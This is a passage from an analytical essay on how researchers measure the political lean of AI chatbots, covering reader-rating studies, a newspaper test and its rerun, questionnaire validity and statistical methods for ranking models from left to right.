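Researchers can also ask readers whether a text seems slanted, instead of labelling its stance. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) describes how Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this with 24 models from eight companies. Americans compared pairs of the models' answers to 30 political questions without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each.

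Readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the answers. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. However, the average ratings for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later round with models released by late summer 2025, in which all the major models except Gemini scored as noticeably left-leaning. He writes that even Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost all models, but his own breakdown shows that they saw it in three out of five.

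The readers' ratings varied from chatbot to chatbot. On the death penalty, they rated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen as left-leaning, one from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. Qwen's answer argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

The number of judgements makes the results look more precise than they are. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, which multiplies the variance of an average by about

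1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 18 ratings and a correlation of 0.1, for example, the variance is 2.7 times as large, and the 180,126 judgements carry about as much information as 67,000 independent ones.

That is still plenty, and having only 30 questions limits the results more. If each model answered every question once and the ratings were evenly spread, each answer got about 250 ratings. That is enough to show quite precisely how Americans read that answer, but adding readers can't show how Americans would read answers to other questions.

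Perceived slant also depends on the reader. In Hall's later round, Republicans saw more left-wing slant in every model than Democrats or independents did. The Democrats' ratings are more informative, because people often mistake their own side's views for neutral ones. Readers in Sweden, who have a different idea of the political centre, might well rate the same answers differently.

A neutral rating also does not mean that an answer is accurate. Harrison reports Hall's warning that a correct statement can seem slanted and a neutral-sounding one can be wrong. In 2024, for example, Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions about values, on which people can disagree even when they agree about the facts.

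Telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant that readers perceived and made the answers more likely to contain words such as "complex" and "balance". Readers' ratings may therefore partly reflect how much hedging an answer contains, and an answer that is hedged throughout can still give one side the better arguments.

### Thirty words or fewer

The Washington Post tested six chatbots in 2026 by checking whether their answers to political questions contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

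| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says that it built Arya on conservative principles. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers.

The test had only 30 questions. GPT-5.5's 80% (24 questions) has a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 90%, and Claude's 43% has an interval of about 27% to 61%.

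The main objection is that the Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. Thirty words leave little room for a second side. A critic reran the test on two of the models and removed the restrictions one after another:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
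| No special instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question was fringe if one of its two answers had little support in the party it was supposed to represent. One such question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Most Republicans would probably say no too, so it makes little sense to count a "no" as left-wing.

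So the Post's figures show which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, much as a forced-choice questionnaire does. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 nearly always gave the left-leaning argument. The figures don't describe what people get when they ask an ordinary question.

The critic's rerun also contains evidence of a lean in longer answers. Under the fairest conditions, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers still favoured the left to some degree, compared with 30% of Claude's, even though most of them presented the other side properly. The word limit didn't create the lean, although it greatly exaggerated how one-sided the answers were.

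### Companies grading their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of their own models' political bias in October and November 2025. According to Hall, both companies assembled a set of political prompts, ran their models on it and had a model score the answers. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias. Anthropic set "even-handedness" as its goal and released its code so that others could repeat the test. Both also considered users who ask politically slanted questions.

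Hall calls this work serious but objects that each company used its own models as the judge. A model may not notice a bias that it shares, and the public is unlikely to trust a company's marks for its own product. He also reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of American readers. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with both companies.)

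The disagreement with readers is the most serious of these problems, because it would remain if the companies swapped judges. It also affects independent research. *IssueBench*, the Swedish study and the rerun of the Post's test all used models to label texts, and in Sweden one Gemini model labelled the output of another. The *IssueBench* labels are better supported because the paper reports how often they matched the researchers' own. Companies could publish a similar comparison, with readers from both parties labelling a sample of the answers.

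Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 includes scores for even-handedness, offering opposing perspectives and refusals. Good scores on these measures wouldn't rule out a default political lean. In the Swedish study, for example, all six models usually argued for whichever side the prompt requested, but Grok still differed from the rest when the prompt didn't request a side.

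## Which issues carry the lean, and whether "libertarian" is the right word

A left-libertarian score can come from leaning left on everything, or from leaning strongly left on some issues and right on others. The PCT can't show the difference, because each axis score is a single sum. Its social axis also combines answers about surveillance and one-party states with answers about sex, religion and raising children, so a model could score as "libertarian" without objecting much to state power.

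### Counting only consistent answers

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, took 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and drew conclusions only from those that a model answered consistently. Each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, one with an added "not" and one reworded to mean the opposite without "not". With six instructions, two orders of the answer labels and 30 repeats, a model gives 2,160 answers per statement.

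A statement has to pass five tests. The model must lean clearly one way across the 30 repeats, which takes about 22 matching answers. It must keep its answer when the paraphrase or the label order changes, and switch sides for both the negated and the opposite version. The models saw every statement in English, so the tests don't cover translation.

The paper charts the share of statements that passed all five tests but doesn't print the numbers. It does give these measures of consistency. The last two columns are Cohen's kappa on 50 of the statements, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect (for negation, 1 means that every answer switched sides):

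| Respondent | Same answer under all six instructions | Paraphrases | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75% | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 67% | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52% | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Six students | n/a | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but did far worse on negation, where the two 7B models did no better than random answers.

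On the statements that passed, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. A tendency to disagree can't explain this, because right-wing parties disagreed with the statements more often than other parties did. Among Llama 2 70B's "disagree" answers, 10% matched left-wing parties and 2.5% matched right-wing ones.

The pattern by issue was less uniform. This is what the medium-sized and large models generally supported, with the number of statements for and against each policy:

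| Policy | Statements for | Statements against | Models' stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 24 | 8 | Support (left) |
| Welfare state | 29 | 9 | Support (left) |
| Liberal society | 31 | 13 | Support (left) |
| Law and order | 14 | 5 | Support (right) |
| Liberal economy | 21 | 34 | Moderate support (right) |
| Restrictive public finance | 10 | 19 | Moderate support (right) |
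| Restrictive migration | 8 | 8 | None |
| Open foreign policy | 11 | 14 | Mostly none |

Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models have political biases but no consistent worldview. The models' support for law and order fits poorly with the usual description of them as libertarian, since a libertarian should oppose much of what that category covers. For example, a model that answers in favor of limiting the secret services' powers to track people online scores against law and order.

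In the table, the four policies that the models supported most clearly are also the four for which most statements are in favour, so a remaining tendency to agree could have contributed to all four results. The scoring formula is meant to correct for this imbalance, and the negation test removes statements when a model agrees with both the statement and its negation. But the paper attributes Llama 2 7B's neutral and negative stances to its greater tendency to disagree, so the correction can't be complete.

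### How the pattern changed in later studies

Later studies have reproduced the left-wing part of the pattern more consistently than the right-wing part. Weeber and colleagues put the same statements to models in five languages and found mostly left-wing stances on every issue except law and order, where some models leaned left and others right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested newer open models on the same statements and found left-wing stances on welfare, the environment, society and migration, but only a weak signal on law and order.

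These results make it less likely that a habit of agreeing with statements produced the original pattern. Such a habit should also have kept the law-and-order result strong, and it can't explain a left-wing stance on migration, where the statements are split evenly between left and right.

In their later paper, Ceron and colleagues also looked for the source of the pattern in the training data. The datasets they sampled contained between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across the eight policy issues, the stances in the documents correlated 0.88 with the models' own. Most of the base models already showed this correlation, which suggests that the issue pattern doesn't originate in chat training. However, the correlation is based on only eight issues and doesn't show that the documents caused the models' stances.

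In the Swiss Smartvote results, Barmettler found that models were significantly left of parliament in nine of 13 policy categories. Security was one of the four exceptions, along with foreign policy, ethics, and democracy and media.

American survey questions give a more mixed picture. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, whose study a journal published in 2026, tested 43 models released in 2023 and 2024. They scored four divisive topics (immigration, abortion, the presidential election and which party handles issues better) with this formula:

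score = (D − R) / N × (1 − H / log₂3),

where D and R are the numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, N is the total and H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they all fall in one category. The score runs from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic). Of the 41 models with enough answers, 12 were to the right of zero, though none went beyond −0.4. That is a much larger minority than on the PCT.

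Like the World Values Survey measure, the formula moves inconsistent models' scores towards zero. A model that gave the Democratic answer 80% of the time and the Republican one 20% of the time would score only 0.33, which the study classes as centre-left. The questions are sorted by topic, but the results combine the four divisive topics into one score, so they can't show whether the lean comes from abortion or immigration.

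For five other topics, Peng and colleagues measured how much concern or knowledge a model's answers expressed, rather than which party they agreed with. Average concern was 3.15 out of 5 for climate change and 3.51 for discrimination. Some centre-right models had among the highest scores for concern about discrimination, which is another sign that one partisan score doesn't predict a model's position on every issue.

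### What the social axis measures

Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether "libertarian" is the right word by giving models two online questionnaires besides the PCT. The PCT combines views on authority and social progress in one social axis. 8Values has separate scales for liberty and social progress, and SapplyValues has separate scales for authority and cultural progressivism.

The multitrait–multimethod analysis compares the same trait across tests. If two scales measure the same thing, models that score high on one should score high on the other. Scales for different traits should correlate less, even within one questionnaire.

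The economic scales agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 between the PCT and the other two tests. The PCT's social axis correlated at only 0.03 with SapplyValues' authority scale but at 0.72 with its progressivism scale, so the paper ties the axis to cultural progressivism rather than authority.

That conclusion depends on which authority scale one uses. The reported correlations appear to come from seven models with ten wordings each. The paper also lists average scores for a separate group of 26 models, which give the last column here (the signs are set so that a positive number means agreement):

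| PCT axis | Compared with | Seven models | 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 8Values, economic | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Economic | SapplyValues, economic | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Social | 8Values, liberty | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Social | SapplyValues, authority | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Social | 8Values, progress | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Social | SapplyValues, progressivism | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The economic agreement is weaker in the larger group. One likely reason is that the smaller group includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored +3.0 on the PCT's economic axis while the other six scored between −2.5 and −6.3. A single outlier like this can push a correlation close to 1.

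The PCT's social axis matches 8Values' liberty scale at least as closely as it matches either test's progress scale. SapplyValues' authority scale is the outlier, and it had almost no relationship with 8Values' liberty scale either (−0.19). Some of its statements are about the size of the state, such as whether only the government can regulate organisations fairly and whether state schools are a bad idea, so a model with ordinary left-wing views on public services would gain authority points on them.

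The correlations show that the PCT's social axis can't separate liberty from progressivism, not that it has nothing to do with liberty. One would expect this from the test's statements, since only about half a dozen are directly about obedience or state power, while 11 come under the headings of religion and sex.

All 26 models were on the progressive side of both progressivism scales. On liberty, 25 were on the libertarian side of the PCT and 23 on the liberty side of 8Values, but only five were on the liberty side of SapplyValues. "Culturally progressive" is therefore better supported than "libertarian". "Libertarian" describes most models' PCT coordinates, but whether it describes their attitude to the state depends on the questionnaire.

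The same figures show that the paper's text counts 26 models and its chart counts 33 because the chart adds the seven from the wording experiment. The libertarian-left share is 25 of 26 (96.2%) or 31 of 33 (93.9%), and neither matches the reported 96.3%. The two exceptions among the 33 are Command R, which is slightly on the authoritarian side, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which is on the economic right.

In the paper, chat training made Llama 3 70B score as less libertarian but more progressive. Its social score on the PCT moved from −4.31 to −2.72, while its progressivism score on SapplyValues rose from −3.12 to +2.81. But the base model's libertarian score may reflect a habit of disagreeing rather than libertarian views, because its full PCT score of (−0.49, −4.31) was close to the (0, −4.36) that probably comes from strongly disagreeing with everything.

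*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, reviews the scales psychologists have developed over several decades to measure authoritarianism. One component of authoritarianism is submission, a general acceptance of what established authorities say and do. *AuAu* also warns that reversing an authoritarian statement may not measure the opposite of authoritarianism. Someone who rejects "children must learn discipline" isn't necessarily a libertarian, so even a good authoritarianism scale might only show that a model is not authoritarian.

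### Sentiment towards real politicians

A model's leanings can also show up when nobody asks for its opinion. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) had seven models judge whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the politician it named. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news, in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million judgements. In a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", the right answer doesn't depend on who X is.

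To measure how much the name mattered, they calculated

IC = (1/m) Σ_i H(Y_i),

where m is the number of sentences and H(Y_i) is the entropy of the labels that sentence i received across all the names. A model that ignored the names would score zero. None did, in any language.

On average, the models judged the same sentences more positively when the sentences named politicians of the left, centre-left or centre, and more negatively when they named politicians of the right or far right. The differences were greater in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and greater in larger models. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3 8B, which had no significant bias against far-right politicians in Arabic.

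The researchers then replaced each politician with an invented name that fit the politician's gender, birth year and country. Most of the differences disappeared, so the models were reacting to who the politicians were and not just to how their names sounded. The models still rated women's names slightly higher and Russian and non-Western names slightly lower.

Elbouanani and colleagues describe the result as a left-libertarian bias, but the social axis on their chart runs from socially progressive to socially conservative. Their evidence therefore supports "culturally progressive" more directly than "libertarian". It also doesn't show that the models favor left-wing policies, because centrists did well too, and a model trained on a lot of critical news about far-right politicians might predict more criticism when one is mentioned.

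### Patterns that appear in more than one instrument

Several of these results are less independent than they look. The two papers by Ceron's teams and the one by Weeber and colleagues use the same 239 statements, 60 of which come from the Smartvote questionnaire that Barmettler used. The three online tests also share statements, which explains some of their agreement. "All authority should be questioned" is in both the PCT and 8Values, and the PCT and SapplyValues share a statement against buying and selling land.

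If instruments that share statements count as one, the patterns have this much support:

| Pattern | Evidence | Independent instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Left of centre overall | Online tests, voting advice statements, World Values Survey items, American writing tasks | Several |
| Culturally progressive | Online tests, voting advice statements, World Values Survey items | At least two |
| Negative towards the far right | Sentiment towards politicians, motions labelled with a party's name | Two |
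| For environmental protection and welfare | Voting advice statements | One |
| For law and order | 19 of the 239 voting advice statements | One, and weaker in later models |
| Against state authority | PCT and 8Values for, SapplyValues against | Disputed |

The overall lean is the best-supported finding, but it has exceptions. Röttger and colleagues found it in writing tasks in the United States, but Bruinsma and colleagues didn't clearly find it in theirs in Sweden. The support for environmental protection and welfare may well be general, since it recurs across models and languages, but asking different questions about those issues would test this better than asking another model the same ones.

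## Whether models can be ranked from left to right

It is harder to tell which model leans furthest left than to tell whether most models lean left, because the distances between models are usually much smaller than their distances from zero. In English, the five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested had an average economic score of −5.64, but two of them typically differed by only 0.58 points. Switching to Spanish changed a model's score by 0.80 points on average, which is about a seventh of the average distance from zero but more than the typical gap between two models.

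If every model moved 0.80 points in the same direction, their order would stay the same. The order can change when some models move more than others or in the opposite direction.

### Five models in English and French

These are the models in order of their economic scores on the official PCT:

| Place | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (furthest left) | Qwen-2.5, −6.28 | GPT-5.2, −7.43 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, −5.71 | GPT-4o, −6.62 |
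| 3 | GPT-4o, −5.68 | Mistral Large, −6.18 |
| 4 | GPT-3.5, −5.65 | Qwen-2.5, −5.96 |
| 5 | Mistral Large, −4.87 | GPT-3.5, −0.87 |

The five models form ten pairs, and on the economic axis four of these reverse order between the two languages. Qwen falls behind GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Mistral, and GPT-3.5 falls behind Mistral. On the social axis, five pairs reverse. Between English and Spanish, four pairs reverse on each axis. The four on the economic axis all involve Mistral, which moves from last place to first.

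Two unrelated orderings would reverse five of the ten pairs on average, so the English order predicts the French one poorly. With only five models, though, an order that predicts moderately well could also do this badly by chance. Changing the questionnaire reversed a smaller share of pairs in *Only a Little to the Left*, where the base and chat models were far apart.

A reversal means little if the two models were practically tied to begin with. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are within 0.07 points of each other in English, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that the order of models this close may change from one run to the next. As it happens, none of the four French reversals is between two of these three. But some of the other gaps are also small compared with the variation between runs. The paper gives the variance of each score over its four runs, from which one can work out a standard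 error for each gap:

| Pair (further left in English first) | Gap in English | Gap in French, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 and GPT-5.2 | 0.56 (1.4 standard errors) | 1.47 (6.6) |
| Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o | 0.59 (1.5) | 0.66 (2.7) |
| Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large | 1.41 (3.8) | 0.22 (1.0) |
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large | 0.78 (4.2) | 5.31 (12) |

GPT-3.5 and Mistral are the only pair clearly apart in both languages. In each of the other three pairs, the models could easily be tied in one of the two languages. The models' relative positions still changed. For example, GPT-5.2 moved about two points to the left relative to Qwen, well beyond the variation between runs. But the data don't establish that Qwen was ever further left than GPT-5.2.

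Three of the four reversals (all but Qwen and Mistral) also appear with the machine-translated French questionnaire, though both comparisons use the same English scores. The machine translation also produces a new reversal, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, but these models were 0.03 points apart in English and are best treated as tied.

### Why a 97% share for the model doesn't settle the order

Sakhawat and colleagues appear to show the opposite. They gave three political questionnaires to seven models with each of the ten lead-ins from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, and split the variance of the scores into a part due to the model and a part due to the wording. The measure is eta-squared:

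η² = (sum of squares for the factor) / (total sum of squares).

For the model factor, the numerator is ten times the sum of the squared distances between each model's average over the ten wordings and the overall average. The denominator is the sum of the squared distances of all 70 scores from the overall average. An η² of 0.97 therefore means that replacing every score with its model's average would keep 97% of the variance.

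On the five scales in the paper's main table, the model accounts for 90% to 98% of the variance and the wording for less than 2%. On the PCT's economic axis, the shares are 96.9% and 0.5%. Barmettler cites this result as evidence that relative comparisons between models are robust.

The wording share, however, counts only shifts that all the models have in common. A score has several components:

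score = overall average + model effect + wording effect + interaction + noise.

The wording effect is the same for every model, so it drops out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Only the interaction, which is the extra shift of a particular model under a particular wording, can reorder models (apart from noise). Two invented cases show the difference:

| | Model A, wording 1 | Model A, wording 2 | Model B, wording 1 | Model B, wording 2 |
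|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | −5 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Interaction only | −5 | −3 | −3 | −5 |

In the first case, the order of the models never changes, although wording accounts for 80% of the variance. In the second, the order reverses even though wording accounts for none of the variance, because both wordings average −4.

Sakhawat and colleagues don't report the interaction between model and wording in the main text or the appendix. They couldn't have separated it from noise, because each model answered each questionnaire only once per wording. On the PCT's economic axis, the interaction and the noise together make up the remaining 2.6% of the variance, which is too little to reorder models that are far apart. SapplyValues' authority scale is the outlier in the appendix, whose figures differ somewhat from the main table's. On that scale, the model accounts for only 73% of the variance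 and the wording for about 1%, which leaves roughly a quarter unexplained.

The data from Levy Yeyati and colleagues show how misleading a small common effect can be. Applying the same calculation to their economic scores, with languages in place of wordings, gives these shares:

| Data | Model | Wording or language | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, ten wordings | 96.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
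| Five models, three languages | 54% | 0.4% | 45% |
| The same without GPT-3.5 | 7% | 38% | 55% |

For the five models, language accounts for only 0.4% of the variance, even less than wording does in the other study, though four of the ten pairs of models switch order between English and French. GPT-3.5's move to the right cancels out the others' moves to the left, so the average barely changes. Very little of the 45% is noise, because each score is an average of four runs. Without GPT-3.5, the choice of model accounts for just 7% of the variance, so the four newer models have hardly any general left-to-right order.

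The shares also depend on which models are included. One of Sakhawat and colleagues' seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, is far to the right of the others. Recalculated from the averages and standard deviations in the appendix, the model's share is 99% with Grok and 97% without it, so the high figure doesn't depend on that outlier. The share is lower when the models are closer together. Llama 4 Maverick and the Qwen model are 0.14 points apart, and for those two alone the model's share would be about 16%. Even when the overall share is high, the order of a particular pair can be uncertain.

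The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. One changed a short lead-in in a long, otherwise fixed template, for models that were mostly far apart. The other changed the language of the whole questionnaire, for models that were close together.

Even the first study contains a hint that models respond differently to the prompt. Two of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, also took the PCT ten times with no lead-in. Gemini was to the left of Llama in both conditions, by 1.1 points without a lead-in and 2.3 points with one. The providers may have updated the models between the two sets of tests, so the lead-in isn't necessarily what widened the gap.

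### Putting an interval on a rank

A ranking needs its own measure of uncertainty, and intervals around the individual scores can't supply it. A researcher who has answers to every statement under many prompt configurations could proceed as follows:

1. Put the same statements to every model under the same configurations.
2. Draw a new set of configurations and a new set of statements from the originals, with replacement, and use the same draw for all the models.
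3. Recalculate each model's score and rank the models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Report the middle 95% of each model's ranks and, for each pair, how often one model came out to the left of the other.

If only the variation between runs is counted, GPT-5.2 has about a 54% chance of being to the left of GPT-4o in English, close to the 50% expected for a tie.

This percentage describes the order of the averages, not of the results from a single prompt. Suppose one model is on average 0.3 points to the left of another, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1.2 across 300 configurations. The standard error of the average gap is then 0.07, so the order of the averages is fairly certain. But if the gaps follow a bell curve, the first model is further left in only about 60% of the configurations. A user who asks one question in one way would often see the opposite order, so the researcher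 should report both percentages.

Using the same draw for every model matters because models often react alike to a statement or a prompt. The variance of a gap is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is large if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that model A scores −4 and model B −3, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 1. The intervals overlap, and many readers would conclude that the models can't be told apart. If the errors are unrelated, the gap of 1 has an interval of plus or minus 1.4, and those readers are right. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.45, and A is clearly to the left of B.

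Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap, although intervals that don't overlap do indicate a difference. Pairing the models' results doesn't make the comparison more precise when the models react differently to the same change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 moved in opposite directions in French, so averaging over languages would leave the gap between them more uncertain than if their errors were unrelated.

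When several models are nearly tied, resampling the data can give rank intervals that are too narrow, because it treats tiny chance differences in score as real. The economists Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed confidence sets for ranks that avoid this by working from the differences between scores. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for the method and illustrates it by ranking countries on school achievement.

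To find the possible ranks of one model, the researcher calculates an interval for its gap with each of the others. The intervals have to be wider than usual, so that there is a 95% chance that all of them are right at once. If L models are clearly to its left and R models are clearly to its right, then out of p models its rank is somewhere from

L + 1 to p − R.

With slightly wider intervals that cover the gaps between all pairs of models, the statement holds for every model's rank at the same time. The method can also list the models that might be furthest left, which would be a more honest answer to "which chatbot is the most left-wing?" than a single name. Unlike an older package that Chetverikov and colleagues mention, it doesn't assume that the scores are independent, so it can handle models that answered the same prompts. But its guarantee is only approximate for small samples, such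 as 18 economic statements. More recent work, including *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025), addresses that problem.

A rough version for the five models counts a gap as clear if it exceeds 3.3 standard errors, a strict threshold that allows for ten comparisons based on only four runs:

| Model | Possible ranks in English | Possible ranks in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 1–4 | 2–4 |
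| GPT-5.2 | 1–4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1–4 | 2–4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1–4 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 5 | 2–4 |

GPT-3.5 and Mistral are the only models whose English and French rank ranges do not overlap. These ranges reflect only the variation between runs, and most would probably be wider if they also accounted for other wordings and other statements.

### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons are most reliable when one model scores far from the rest, and that model is usually Grok. Among the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested with a fixed prompt, Grok 4 was the furthest right on the economic scales of all three questionnaires. The newer Grok 4.1 Fast was about 5.5 points to the right of its nearest neighbour on the PCT, and the standard deviation of its score across wordings was only 0.35.

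Role-play gives a similar result. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, and had three models score the replies from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven averaged between +25 and +39, and Grok averaged −8. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average isn't significantly different from zero, but its 33-point gap to the next model is more than four standard errors, even without pairing the scenarios. Grok's rank is therefore clearer than its side of the scale, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

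Zero is a doubtful reference point in that study, too. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply, the judges scored it at +15.5. If that error were the same for every model, it would shift all the scores but leave the order intact. One of the three judges was a Grok model, which matters more for the ranking because a judge may treat some models' replies differently from others'.

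The claim that Grok is to the right of the other models is still too general unless it specifies the version of Grok and the test used. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some evaluations placing Grok in the left-leaning majority. Grok 3 mini agreed most with the Greens and the Social Democrats on the Wahl-O-Mat, and Grok 4.20 voted against nearly every Swiss proposal, whichever side it came from. In the Swedish writing tasks, however, Bruinsma and colleagues found that Grok's positions had the lowest average correlation with the other models'.

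Large models can also be separated from very small ones, but the difference isn't really political. The smallest Gemma model that Debevc and colleagues tested hardly responded to the content of the statements, so a table that places it to the right of the larger Gemma models mostly ranks them by how well they respond to that content.

Comparisons between similar models are much less reliable. On the economic axis, 71% of the largest Gemma model's answers were on the left, compared with 67% for the largest Qwen. The standard errors are below one percentage point, so the difference appears to hold across prompts. But it amounts to less than one of the 18 statements, so a slightly different questionnaire could reverse it.

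Small changes in score can also reorder the middle of a long ranking. Eight of Sakhawat and colleagues' 26 models have economic scores between −4.19 and −3.65, so a shift of about half a point can move a model from eighth place to fifteenth. Switching two average statements from "disagree" to "agree" can change a score by more than that. The models at the two ends of the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro at −6.5 and Grok 4 at −0.4, are about six points apart and far less likely to change places.

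How closely models cluster in the middle depends on the instrument. On the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire, Barmettler found that pairs of leading models agreed more than pairs of politicians from the same party did, at 92.3% compared with 88.6%. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports wide variation among 43 models, which it placed on the same scales as American legislators, judges and voters. Models are easier to rank when they are more spread out, but their order on one instrument may not carry over to another. In Barmettler's study, a model's place on Smartvote did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

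Scores from different papers shouldn't be combined into one ranking. GPT-4o scored −5.68 on the English PCT in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study but −2.81 in Sakhawat and colleagues'. GPT-5 scored −5.39 in the second study, 2.6 points to the left of GPT-4o. Combining GPT-4o's score from the first study with GPT-5's from the second would instead place GPT-4o to the left of GPT-5.
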